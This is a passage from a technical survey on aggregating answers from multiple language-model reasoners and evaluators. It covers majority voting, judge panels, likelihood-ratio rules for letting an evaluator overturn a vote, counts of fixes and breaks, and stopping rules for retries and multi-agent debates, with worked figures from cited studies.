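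These results seem to contradict the evidence against self-checking. One explanation for the maths test is that the checkers were not shown the user's misleading objection, which gave them an advantage over the generator. Another is that each test used a single prompt, and the checkers happened to recognise the right answer to that problem more often than not. On a problem where they usually prefer a wrong answer, adding checkers would make the system more likely to return it.

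Watts and Sokol prove that failures can fall exponentially as cost rises, provided that some good output has a higher approval rate than every bad one. Nobody can confirm this condition in advance for questions whose answers are unknown. In the tests, some bad outputs were more convincing than others. A more cautious version of the formula, which allows for this, predicted failure rates of 17.2% and 4.2%.

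Running the checkers one at a time can save money at any threshold. If four of six checkers must approve, the program can stop as soon as it has four approvals or three rejections.

### More judges or a better one

Across many questions, taking repeated votes from one judge improves its accuracy very little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The correlation between its votes' errors was at least 0.94.

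Like reasoners, judges from different companies share errors, and the best ones may share the most. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), several panels of judges chose the better of two responses. The frontier panel was GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The small panel had five open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters. The mixed panel combined these two panels with three Gemini models.

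| Panel | Judges | Average judge right | Error correlation | Independent votes | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Frontier | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Mixed | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

These figures are for 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general test of judges. The mixed panel had by far the most independent votes but was slightly less accurate than the panel of three frontier judges. On 300 pairs about safety, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time and the frontier panel 68.0%, below the 71% average of its own members. Adding weaker judges seems to improve accuracy when the strong ones do poorly and to reduce it slightly otherwise.

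Other comparisons favour a single good judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median score from several judges on seven grading tasks, and the median was not clearly better than the most accurate judge alone on any of them. Kohli tried two more sophisticated ways of combining nine judges' votes, including weighting each judge by its accuracy. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

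A builder with a fixed budget should spend it first on one evaluator that is stronger than the reasoners. A panel of evaluators is worth the extra calls if it beats the best single evaluator on labelled questions where the reasoners disagree. The threshold should be chosen on a separate set of questions.

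## Deciding when the evaluator may overturn the majority

Once the evaluator has judged a disputed question, the program still has to turn the verdict into an answer. It can use the verdict in four ways:

| Use | What the program does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Returns the candidate that the evaluator prefers | Replaces right majority answers |
| Veto | Withholds the majority answer if the evaluator finds a flaw in it | Leaves questions unanswered |
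| Extra vote | Adds the verdict to the count | Rarely changes the result |
| Another round | Sends the question back to the reasoners | A right reasoner may give in to the others |

The free-form judge that Agrawal and colleagues tested is an example of selection. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a veto for fact-checking. A panel of models labels a claim as supported or refuted, and a validator examines the parts of the claim separately. If the evidence on those parts is materially mixed, the program changes the label to "conflicting". Otherwise, it withholds the verdict if the panel's average confidence is too low.

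Sending a question back can make the program lose a right answer it already had. *SLMJury* (2026) found that, in debates between three copies of Qwen3-4B, 35% to 40% of the cases that began with a disagreement had wrong arguments sway the agent with the right answer.

### Counting fixes and breaks

A *fix* replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one, and a *break* does the opposite. Swapping one wrong answer for another changes nothing, so:

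```
change in accuracy = (fixes − breaks) / all questions
```

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) write the same quantity as the share of answers changed times the difference between the fraction of changes that are fixes and the fraction that are breaks. For example, if an evaluator changes 10% of answers, and 50% of those changes are fixes and 30% are breaks, accuracy rises by 2 percentage points.

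Counting both fixes and breaks is worthwhile because rules with similar net gains can turn very different numbers of right answers wrong. Ma and Zhang took a majority vote over 16 samples on 150 competition maths questions, then had the same model write eight programs to compute each answer. When five matching programs were enough to overturn the vote, there were 2.81 fixes and 0.67 breaks per 100 cases, a net gain of 2.15 points. Requiring six gave a net gain of 2.59 points, with no breaks.

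Choosing a different answer from the 16 original samples could have fixed fewer than half of the wrong majorities in this experiment, because those samples included the right answer only 43% of the time.

### The likelihood-ratio rule

The vote is already evidence, so a verdict should overturn it only if the verdict is stronger evidence. Bayes' theorem gives a way to compare the two. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

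```
odds after the verdict = odds before × likelihood ratio

                    how often the evaluator approves right answers
likelihood ratio = ------------------------------------------------
                    how often the evaluator approves wrong answers
```

An evaluator that approves 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a likelihood ratio of 4, so if the odds that an answer is right are 1:2, its approval raises them to 2:1.

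Now suppose the evaluator approves a challenger, meaning an answer other than the majority's. Agrawal and colleagues let the challenger win only if its new odds are higher than the majority's odds:

```
likelihood ratio > odds that the majority is right
                   / odds that the challenger is right
```

They estimated the odds from part of their GSM8K data, where each question had four samples:

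| Votes for the answer | Right | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 9.7% | 0.107 |
| 2 of 4 | 51.1% | 1.04 |
| 3 of 4 | 77.8% | 3.50 |

The evaluator needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 (3.50 ÷ 0.107) to overturn a 3–1 vote and 9.7 to overturn a 2–1–1 vote. In a 2–2 tie, the two answers start out equally likely, so any ratio above 1 is enough to choose between them.

The measured ratios were:

| Checker | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
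|---|---|---|---|
| Small model checking itself | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.5 | 11.8 | 48.9 |

On GSM8K, the self-checker's approval is only strong enough to break a tie. Adding its rejection of the majority answer helps little, since the two verdicts together have a ratio of at most about 2.3. The independent checker meets every threshold, which explains why it alone raised accuracy.

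A high ratio means that an approval is trustworthy, but approvals may still be rare. On JEEBench, gpt-oss-120b approved only 25% of correct solutions under the structured ESV prompt.

### A less strict version

The rule above is stricter than necessary because it leaves the majority's odds unchanged after the verdict. At most one of the answers can be right, so evidence for the challenger is also evidence against the majority.

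Take a 3–1 vote and an evaluator with a ratio of 20. Its approval raises the challenger's probability from 9.7% to 68%. The rule still credits the majority with 78%, and the two can't both be true. Applying Bayes' theorem to all the possibilities at once reduces the majority to 27%, so the program should switch. The corrected bar uses probabilities in place of odds:

```
likelihood ratio > P(majority right) / P(challenger right)
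```

This assumes that the evaluator is equally likely to approve a wrong challenger whether or not the majority is right. With the same GSM8K figures, the threshold falls from 32 to 8.0 for a 3–1 vote and from 9.7 to 5.3 for a 2–1–1 vote, and stays at 1 for a tie. The self-checker still falls short of it except on ties.

The results fit the lower bar better, though the numbers are small. When Agrawal and colleagues re-estimated the stricter bar for 3–1 votes on all their GSM8K data, it was 51.9, just above the checker's ratio of 47.5. But the checker's 14 overturns of these votes produced 10 fixes and 2 breaks. On MATH-500, the bar was 27.9 and the checker's ratio only 11.8, yet all five overturns were fixes. Overturning was safer still when agreement was weaker. On GSM8K, 52 overturns of ties, 2–1–1 votes and four-way splits produced 51 fixes and no breaks.

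The evaluator can veto the majority answer even when no other candidate is convincing. On GSM8K, gpt-oss-120b failed to approve 13.3% of right solutions and 98.2% of wrong ones. If it fails to approve the leading answer in a 3–1 vote, the odds that the answer is right fall from 3.50 to 0.47, or from a 78% chance to 32%. That is a good reason to withhold the answer or refer it to a person. The same verdict from a self-checker lowers the chance only to 70%.

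### When a single vote matters

An evaluator whose verdict counts as an ordinary vote has very little power. With seven voters and two options, replacing one ballot can change the result of a 4–3 vote but not a 5–2 vote, however accurate or correlated the voters are. In a six-voter panel that treats ties as rejections, replacing one ballot can turn a 3–3 tie into an approval or a 4–2 approval into a rejection, but it can't overturn a 4–2 rejection.

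Whether such a change helps is a separate matter. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, drew seven answers from one model, used the answer key to mark each as right or wrong, and replaced a randomly chosen ballot with another model's answer, marked the same way. If three of the seven were right, the majority was wrong. The replacement fixes this if it is right and takes the place of one of the four wrong ballots. If four were right, the replacement causes a break if it is wrong and takes the place of one of the four right ballots. For questions decided by one vote, the average gain is therefore:

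```
gain = 4/7 × [ P(3 right) × P(evaluator right, given 3 right)
             − P(4 right) × P(evaluator wrong, given 4 right) ]
```

Shu tested two models on 190 hard problems from MATH-500, repeating the experiment three times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the evaluator and twice with the roles reversed:

| | DeepSeek checks GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini checks DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| One-vote cases | 59 of 570 | 51 of 380 |
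| Majority wrong | 33 | 13 |
| Evaluator right on these | 31 | 6 |
| Majority right | 26 | 38 |
| Evaluator wrong on these | 6 | 16 |

In the one-vote cases, the change with DeepSeek as evaluator is 4/7 × (31 − 6)/59, or +24.2 points. With GPT-4o-mini, it is 4/7 × (6 − 16)/51, or −11.2 points. Over all cases, the changes are about +2.5 points for DeepSeek and −1.5 points for GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-4o-mini made the results worse partly because it was a weaker solver than DeepSeek, the model it was checking (63% right against 84%). Most of DeepSeek's narrow majorities were also already right, so there were more correct answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix.

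An evaluator can also match the panel's overall accuracy and still fail on close votes. In a test on programming problems, GPT-4.1-mini was right 87% of the time overall, about the same as the panel members, but only 36% of the time on one-vote cases. The resulting change was −24.5 points, though its size is very uncertain because it comes from only 14 cases across nine problems.

#### Why ordinary voting did less harm

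Marking every ballot as right or wrong counts all the wrong answers together. An ordinary vote counts each wrong answer separately, which protects the right answer. Suppose the right answer has four votes and three different wrong answers have one each. If the wrong answers are counted together, replacing a right ballot with a wrong one turns a 4–3 win into a 3–4 loss. In an ordinary vote, the right answer still leads 3–2 even if the new ballot matches one of the existing wrong answers.

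When Shu reanalysed the maths results as an ordinary vote, with ties counted as wrong, GPT-4o-mini's effect shrank from −11.2 to −0.9 points, indistinguishable from zero. Its wrong answers were usually new ones that couldn't overtake the leading answer. DeepSeek still gained 15.0 points on the 158 cases where the margin was at most two votes. The limit is two because replacing one vote can take it from the leading answer and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two.

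The harmful result is therefore mainly a concern for schemes whose reasoners vote "correct" or "incorrect" on a proposed answer. A scheme that counts separate answers has some protection, though less when the reasoners all make mistakes that lead to the same wrong answer.

#### Giving the verdict more weight

The evaluator can have more influence than a single vote. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had a panel of seven models judge whether 3,241 programs were correct, then used a fifth of each program's test suite as the evaluator. One vote decided 16.2% of the panel's judgments.

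| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Panel alone | 82.4% |
| Tests replace a random judge's vote | 84.3% |
| Tests decide every one-vote case | 85.6% |
| Best single judge | 87.2% |
| Tests alone | 87.6% |

Letting the tests decide close votes worked better than giving them an ordinary vote, but ignoring the panel and using only the tests worked better still. The tests came from the same suite that defined the right answer, so although they could miss a bug, they could never reject a correct program, an advantage most evaluators lack.

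Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive how much each vote should count when an evaluator scores every solution. Under their assumptions, the program should add up these weights for each answer and return the answer with the highest total:

```
weight = log( how common the score is on right solutions
              / how common it is on wrong solutions )
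       + log( q × (m − 1) / (1 − q) )
```

Here *q* is the chance that a reasoner gets the question right, and *m* is the number of candidate answers. The first term is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and the second reflects how reliable the reasoner is.

Suppose there are three candidates and *q* is 0.5, so the second term is log 2, or 0.69. Answer A has two votes, each with a score that is five times as common on wrong solutions as on right ones. Each vote has a weight of −0.92, so the second vote lowers A's total to −1.83. Answer B has one vote, with a score four times as common on right solutions as on wrong ones, so its weight is 2.08. Answer C has one vote with an uninformative score, so its weight is 0.69. B wins because it has the highest total.

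The best weights varied widely among the 35 pairs of reasoner and evaluator that Kuang and colleagues tested, so a builder needs labelled examples to set them. A simple version of the calibrated weights outperformed votes weighted by raw scores while using 37% of the computation on one set of maths problems and 21% on another. The derivation assumes that the reasoners' solutions are independent given the right answer, so the resulting weights count a mistake too heavily when several solutions share it.

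### Judges that broke more than they fixed

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a judge could recover correct answers that had been outvoted. Three agents, running on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered separately, debated for two rounds and then voted. Of 1,754 debates, 686 ended in a 2–1 split, and the minority was correct in 175 of those (25.5%).

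GPT-4o then read each full transcript and chose an answer. It made 70 fixes and 94 breaks, which lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 points. A small trained classifier made 39 fixes and 9 breaks, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points. The classifier combined many decision trees and used 22 features of the debate, such as how often agents changed their minds and how many endorsements each side received. GPT-4o supplied eight of these by rating the arguments, but the classifier still made 32 fixes and 7 breaks without them.

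The comparison favours the classifier in some ways. It learned from labelled debates on the same benchmarks, while the judge had no examples. He et al. also chose a separate threshold for each of the six benchmarks, using the same predictions they used to measure the gain. The thresholds ranged from 0.60 to 0.94, and some rested on very little data (ARC-Challenge had only 33 splits). The best single threshold for all six, also chosen after seeing the results, gave a gain of 1.1 points. All 20 repeats with different random seeds showed a gain, but they reused the same debates, so they don't show how the method would do on new questions.

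The count of breaks may also be too high. The totals count the majority as right in all 511 splits where the minority was wrong, but both answers can be wrong on maths and most multiple-choice questions. If 24 of the judge's 94 breaks only swapped one wrong answer for another, the judge did no net harm.

GPT-4o also did badly on the task in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where models planned disaster-response work by connecting specialised tools, such as one for mapping floods. GPT-4o compared up to three of the most popular plans, with the tools' specifications but no vote counts. Across nine sets of candidate plans, it fixed 90 wrong answers and spoiled 175 right ones. It chose a plan with more steps in 53% of the cases where it spoiled a right answer, compared with 28% of those where it fixed a wrong one, which suggests that it favoured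 longer plans too readily.

### Why the results differ

The same arithmetic applies to the successes and the failures. An evaluator can fix a question only if the majority is wrong and a right answer is available to choose, and it can break a question only if the majority is right. Fixes outnumber breaks when:

```
share of fixable questions fixed     breakable questions
--------------------------------  >  -------------------
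share of breakable questions broken   fixable questions
```

These are the figures for five of the evaluators, all on questions where the reasoners disagreed:

| Evaluator | Fixed | Broken | Ratio achieved | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, free-form, GSM8K | 67 of 71 | 1 of 185 | 175 | 2.6 |
| Small models checking themselves, GSM8K | 18 of 71 | 57 of 185 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o, debates | 70 of 175 | 94 of 511 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
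| Trained classifier, debates | 39 of 175 | 9 of 511 | 12.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o, disaster plans | 90 of 181 | 175 of 638 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

GPT-4o's verdicts were informative in both experiments, since it was about twice as likely to correct a wrong majority as to overturn a right one. But right majorities were about three times as common as wrong ones it could fix, so it spoiled more answers than it fixed. The classifier fixed fewer questions than GPT-4o but succeeded because it left nearly all the right majorities alone.

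Several differences could explain why gpt-oss-120b did so much better:

- **Relative strength.** It was checking models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was judging debates that included the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. This explanation has the best support, because Agrawal and colleagues changed only the checker and turned a loss into a gain.
- **Accuracy on disputed questions.** Overall accuracy can hide a collapse on close votes, as it did for GPT-4.1-mini in Shu's programming test. Arithmetic is also easier to check than a plan or a commonsense judgment.
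- **Error correlation.** GPT-4.1-mini's errors had a correlation of 0.53 with those of individual panel members. But in the maths tests, the correlation was 0.07 for both the helpful evaluator and the harmful one, so different mistakes don't make up for weak ability. He and colleagues blame shared blind spots for GPT-4o's failure without measuring them.
- **What the evaluator saw.** The free-form judge read one solution per answer, reasoned before choosing and could reject them all. In the debates, GPT-4o read two rounds of agents trying to persuade one another and had to reply with only an answer. Hiding the vote counts isn't enough by itself, since GPT-4o didn't see them in the disaster-planning test either.

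The debates may also have left GPT-4o with harder cases, because the agents had already had two chances to resolve their disagreements. Beating a majority vote is often hard for an ordinary judge in such systems. Yang and colleagues found that an ordinary judge averaged 55.8% across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, against 56.3% for a majority vote.

When the evaluator is much stronger than the reasoners, keeping the reasoners' vote may be a mistake. Ma and Zhang let Qwen3-30B overturn the vote of a weaker 8-billion-parameter model whenever at least five of Qwen3-30B's eight answers agreed. This raised accuracy by 14.0 points, but a plain vote among those eight answers scored 0.4 points higher, well within the margin of error.

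### Choosing the rule from labelled disputes

A builder can test every overturning rule on the same set of verdicts, without calling the evaluator again for each rule:

1. **Collect disputed questions.** Run the reasoners on questions with known answers and keep only those that fall below the agreement threshold.
2. **Record the verdicts.** Run the evaluator once on each disputed question, with the prompt and candidates it will see in use. Record its choice, any flaws it found and the vote split.
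3. **Count the outcomes.** For each type of split, record the fixable and breakable questions, the fixes, the breaks and the swaps between wrong answers.
4. **Compare a few simple rules.** Reasonable options are never overturning, breaking ties only, overturning narrow votes and always following the evaluator. If a break costs more than a missed fix, subtract more than one point for it.
5. **Test the winner on new questions.** Use questions that played no part in choosing the rule, and keep different versions of the same question in the same group.

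The last step matters because a rule can look good by luck. Chen and colleagues tried to improve their GPT-4o evaluator by letting it overturn only narrow votes. The best limit, a margin of at most 15% of the votes, gave 31 fixes and 27 breaks. When they chose the limit on some runs and tested it on another, the totals were 38 fixes and 39 breaks. Limiting the evaluator to close votes removed most of its harm but produced no reliable gain.

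Small counts are hard to interpret. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 3 in either direction would occur about 23% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 10 to 2 about 4% of the time. If 30% of questions are disputed and a rule changes a fifth of those answers, 200 labelled questions will produce about 12 changes, and some of those will only replace one wrong answer with another.

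When there is too little data to choose a rule for overturns, the safest option is to keep the majority answer and use the evaluator only to break ties. An evaluator with a likelihood ratio even slightly above 1 can help break ties, since neither answer starts with an advantage. Requiring more agreement before an overturn is also cautious, but it doesn't guarantee better overturns. When a stronger model supplied the alternative in Ma and Zhang's tests, 84% of overturns were fixes if seven of its eight answers had to agree, and 54% if all eight did. The 54% figure is based on only five distinct questions, and strict rules often leave too few overturns to tell whether they work.

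## Limiting the number of rounds

When the evaluator rejects the leading answer or approves none of the candidates, the program can try again in several ways:

| Next step | What happens | Why it needs a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | The reasoners answer again without seeing earlier attempts | A lenient evaluator will eventually approve a wrong answer |
| Revision | The reasoners read the evaluator's comments and rewrite | Rewriting can spoil right answers |
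| Discussion | The reasoners read and answer one another | They may settle on a wrong answer or never agree |
| Stronger tier | A more capable model takes over | Each tier costs more than the one before |
| Second evaluator | Another model or a person judges the first verdict | Every new judge could need a judge of its own |

The builder can end a series of tiers or evaluators by making the last one's verdict final. Sampling again, revising and discussing can continue indefinitely, so the builder has to choose a number of rounds.

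### The basic trade-off

Suppose that each round accepts a right answer with probability *a*, accepts a wrong one with probability *b*, and otherwise continues, with probability *c*. The first round produces a share *b* of wrong answers. A share *c* of the questions goes on to a second round, which adds *c* × *b* wrong answers, the third adds *c*² × *b*, and so on. After *R* rounds, the totals are:

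```
wrong          = b × (1 − c^R) / (1 − c)
right          = a × (1 − c^R) / (1 − c)
unresolved     = c^R
average rounds = (1 − c^R) / (1 − c)
```

With *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.3, the formulas give:

| Round limit | Right | Wrong | Unresolved | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 78.0% | 13.0% | 9.0% | 1.30 |
| 3 | 83.4% | 13.9% | 2.7% | 1.39 |
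| None | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% | 1.43 |

With more rounds, more questions get an accepted answer, but some of those answers are wrong. The extra rounds add little work on average, because few questions need the later ones, but they don't make an accepted answer any more reliable. In every row, the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong is *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*), or one in seven. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the same ratio for a program that retries until its evaluator approves an answer.

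### Checking again or answering again

Extra checks on each candidate can make accepted answers more reliable, as in Watts and Sokol's loop. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes independent checks of the same answer, which reduce the evaluator's error, from drawing new answers, which is only a way of searching.

Suppose a reasoner is right 60% of the time, and an evaluator approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The program retries until a candidate passes every check:

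| Checks that must all approve | Wrong, if checks are independent | Wrong, if the same wrong answers always pass | Answers drawn (independent checks) | Checks made (independent checks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 19.8% | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 2.4% | 21.5% | 2.2 | 6.7 |

The third column shows the results if the evaluator accepts the same 30% of wrong answers every time. Extra checks then remove only right answers, so the error rate rises. Repeated verdicts from a single model are usually closer to this case than to independent verdicts.

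### Harder questions stay longer

The basic formula assumes that a question has the same chances in every round. In practice, the questions left after a failed round tend to be hard, and the reasoners repeat their earlier mistakes on them.

Suppose that 80% of questions are easy (*a* = 0.7, *b* = 0.05, *c* = 0.25) and 20% are hard (*a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.3, *c* = 0.5). The averages in the first round are the same as before, but the later rounds are worse:

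| Round | Accepted in this round | Wrong among these, identical questions | Wrong among these, mixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 20–21% | 14.3% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 6% | 14.3% | 28.0% |
| 4 | 2% | 14.3% | 37.1% |

After three rounds, 15.8% of all questions have a wrong answer, compared with 13.9% under the simple formula.

In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), two small models, Ornith and Gemma, attempted 72 tasks. Public checks determined whether an answer was accepted or the model got another attempt, and final tests graded everything afterwards. For Ornith, 17 of the 54 accepted first answers failed the final tests (31%), as did 8 of the 15 accepted second attempts (53%). For Gemma, the figures were 9 of 49 (18%) and 2 of 13 (15%). The samples are too small to settle how much worse second attempts are.

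The early mistakes matter more because no further round could correct the 17 wrong answers that the checks had accepted from Ornith. Even a perfect second attempt on every rejected task would have left Ornith with at most 55 of 72 right.

A builder can choose the limit by running the loop on labelled questions with a high cap on rounds and recording which answers each round accepts. Another round is worth running if the answers it accepts are right more often than the fallback would be on the same questions, by enough to justify the extra computation.

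### When feedback helps and when it hurts

Feedback from the evaluator can make the next attempt better than the last, but it can also lead a reasoner to abandon a right answer. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) models a loop that revises every answer in every round. If revision repairs a fraction *r* of wrong answers and damages a fraction *d* of right ones, accuracy changes as follows:

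```
next accuracy = accuracy × (1 − d) + (1 − accuracy) × r
```

If each round corrects a fraction *r* of the wrong answers and makes a fraction *d* of the right answers wrong, accuracy settles at *r* ÷ (*r* + *d*). With *r* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.1, that is 75%, so the same feedback helps reasoners that start below 75% and harms those that start above it. Reasoners that start at 60% improve to 66% after one round and 69.6% after two, while reasoners that start at 80% fall to 78% and then 76.8%.

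According to the paper, quality can also rise to a peak and then decline. If *r* + *d* is below 1 and the rates are fixed, accuracy moves in only one direction, so a peak requires the rates to change between rounds. They could change if the first revision fixes the easy mistakes and leaves little for later revisions to repair.

Revising only suspicious answers limits the damage, but the evaluator has to be very selective. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the comparison of fixes and breaks to retries, which help on average if:

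```
share of flagged answers that are wrong  >  d / (r + d)
```

In its test, a detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong. Retries repaired 58 of the wrong answers but turned 50 of the 67 right ones wrong, for a net gain of eight. The condition for a net gain was that more than 85.9% of flagged answers be wrong, and 87.6% were. A perfect detector with the same number of retries and the same repair rate would have gained about 66, so the main weakness was the 12% repair rate.

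Precise feedback from a program can work much better. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) asked models to write small workflows in a formal language. When a workflow failed a syntax or data-flow check, the model received the workflow and the error message, and could try again, up to eight attempts in total. In ten runs, GPT-4.1 mini never passed on its first attempt but always passed within eight, and nine of its ten workflows computed the right answer. GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models never passed, so without a limit they might have continued indefinitely. The stronger GPT-4.1 always passed on its first attempt, but only six of its ten workflows computed the right answer, because the checks tested a workflow's form and not its arithmetic.

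Feedback from an unreliable model is more dangerous. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on 696 questions about medical images. In each of five turns, a fresh verifier judged the current answer, and the next attempt received the verifier's verdict and explanation. Of the cases that began with a wrong answer, 75.9% to 98.5% had received at least one false approval by the fifth turn. Final accuracy fell for five of the six models, by as much as 17.2 points.

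Repeated checking alone can make a false approval likely. If an evaluator approves wrong answers 25% of the time and its verdicts are independent, it has a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of approving an answer that stays wrong at least once in five rounds. A program that stops at the first approval would then return the wrong answer.

### What discussion does to agreement

Discussion among reasoners increases agreement on both right and wrong answers. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, ran debates among seven copies of a model acting as judges. On one benchmark, the number of correct judges varied widely at first, but by the second round it was usually zero or seven. In the formula, discussion reduces *c* and can increase both *a* and *b*.

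On some questions, discussion hardly changes models' answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models debate 50 opinion questions. Their final choice matched their initial one in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. How often they reported strong agreement depended heavily on the prompt. They did so in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies when told to seek common ground, and in 9.5% to 19.3% when told to challenge the other side.

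Opinion questions have no right answer for the models to converge on, so positions may move more on maths or factual questions. Still, the result is a good reason for the program to count the reasoners' answers and ignore their statements of agreement. Otherwise, a change of tone in the prompt could end the debate even if no reasoner had changed its answer.

### A sequential test for stopping

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, from May 2026, uses a statistical test to decide after each round whether to continue. Abraham Wald, a statistician, developed the test in the 1940s for experiments that should stop as soon as the evidence is clear. The debate version works as follows:

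1. Three agents (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) complete a round of debate.
2. A judge, also Claude Opus 4.6, scores how closely their positions match, from 0 to 1.
3. The program compares how common that score is in debates that have usefully converged and in debates that have not. It takes the logarithm of the ratio and adds it to a running total.
4. If the total reaches 2.94, the program stops and reports a consensus. If it falls to −2.94, the program stops and reports that there is none. Otherwise, the debate continues, up to eight rounds.

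The thresholds come from the error rates the builder will tolerate. For a 5% chance of each kind of mistake, they are 2.94 and −2.94, where 2.94 is log(0.95 ÷ 0.05).

The paper works through an update using simulated score distributions. A first-round score of 0.85 is about 111 times as common in converged debates as in the others, and the logarithm of 111 is 4.71, so the debate stops at once. A first score of 0.65 adds 1.50, so the debate continues, and a second score of 0.65 brings the total to 2.99, just enough to stop. A first score of 0.20 gives −3.93, which ends the debate without a consensus.

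Before the real test, the study fitted the score distributions on 40 separate questions for each benchmark, using the answer key to separate debates that ended right from those that ended wrong. It then ran each method on about 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Method | GSM8K calls | GSM8K accuracy | MMLU calls | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
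| One vote among three agents | 3 | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% |
| Five rounds of debate | 15 | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% |
| Sequential test | 4.06 | 97.0% | 31.96 | 94.2% |

On GSM8K, almost every debate ended after one round. On MMLU, the test ran to the eight-round cap on 99.5% of questions and used twice as many calls as the five-round debate.

The judge's scores explain the difference. On GSM8K, the fitted average score was 0.85 for debates that ended with the right answer and 0.38 for those that ended with a wrong one. On MMLU, the averages were 0.93 and 0.95. The agents there agreed as closely on wrong options as on right ones, so the score didn't distinguish between them and the running total rarely reached either threshold.

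Anyone planning to use the judge's scores to stop debates should first compare the scores for right and wrong debates. If the scores look alike, more rounds will only add to the cost. Forty questions may be too few for this comparison, because at the accuracies in the table they would include two or three wrong debates on MMLU and perhaps none or one on GSM8K.

A single vote, the simplest method, matched or beat both forms of debate on each benchmark with only three calls. None of the accuracy differences is statistically significant, but these results give no reason to use debate on such questions.

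Wald's guarantees assume that scores in different rounds are independent, which is unlikely when agents have read one another's answers. In simulations, dependence between rounds mattered less than the choice of judge. A strong correlation of 0.6 between successive rounds raised the two error rates from about 1.5% to about 7%, slightly above the 5% target.

### Agreement that lasts

Another round can change the majority answer. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, give the example of three agents who answer 17, 17 and 13 to a problem about prime numbers. After they exchange reasoning, the first agent finds a mistake and the answers become 13, 17 and 13, so stopping at the first majority would have returned the wrong answer.

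Their system, Aegean, therefore has two conditions for stopping:

- **Quorum.** At least α agents give the same answer.
- **Stability.** That answer keeps its quorum for β rounds in a row. If another answer takes the lead, the count starts again.

The defaults are three agents, α = 2, β = 2 and a maximum of five rounds. In the example, the answer 13 first has a quorum in the second round, so it must still have one in the third.

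On GSM8K, requiring a second round of agreement (raising β from 1 to 2) increased Aegean's accuracy from 85% to about 98%. Raising β to 3 or 4 did not improve accuracy further, and the time per problem rose from 4.8 seconds at β = 1 to 9.7 seconds at β = 4.

Raising the quorum, α, improved accuracy only up to a simple majority. With five agents on olympiad problems, accuracy was close to zero at α = 1, when any single answer could end the process, and about 43% at α = 3, 4 or 5. Raising the quorum from three to five increased the average time from 1,346 to 1,695 seconds.

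Ruan and colleagues also compared Aegean with a debate that waits for every agent and runs for a set number of rounds. Aegean scored 97% on GSM8K, compared with 98% for the debate, and 47% on the olympiad problems, compared with 49.5%. Both scored 60% on AIME (an American maths competition). Aegean used 1,300 tokens per GSM8K problem instead of 5,700, but the saving was proportionally smaller on AIME, where it used 46,000 instead of 59,900. Some of its speed comes from cancelling slow agents once enough others agree, which saves time within a round as well as between rounds.

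The paper proves that Aegean's answers never get worse from round to round, but the proof assumes that an agent shown several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. As evidence, the paper reports that Llama 3.1 8B improved from 43% to 79% on MMLU after reading DeepSeek-R1's solutions, while DeepSeek-R1 went from 62% to 63% after reading Llama's. These averages show that a weak model can learn from a strong one, but they don't rule out an agent giving up a right answer, which often happens in debates among equal models.

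A stable answer can also be wrong. If three agents share a misconception, they will meet both conditions as soon as the rules allow. The experiments show that Aegean ends a debate efficiently, but they don't include a comparison with a plain vote on independent answers, so they don't show that debating is better than voting.

### Other stopping rules

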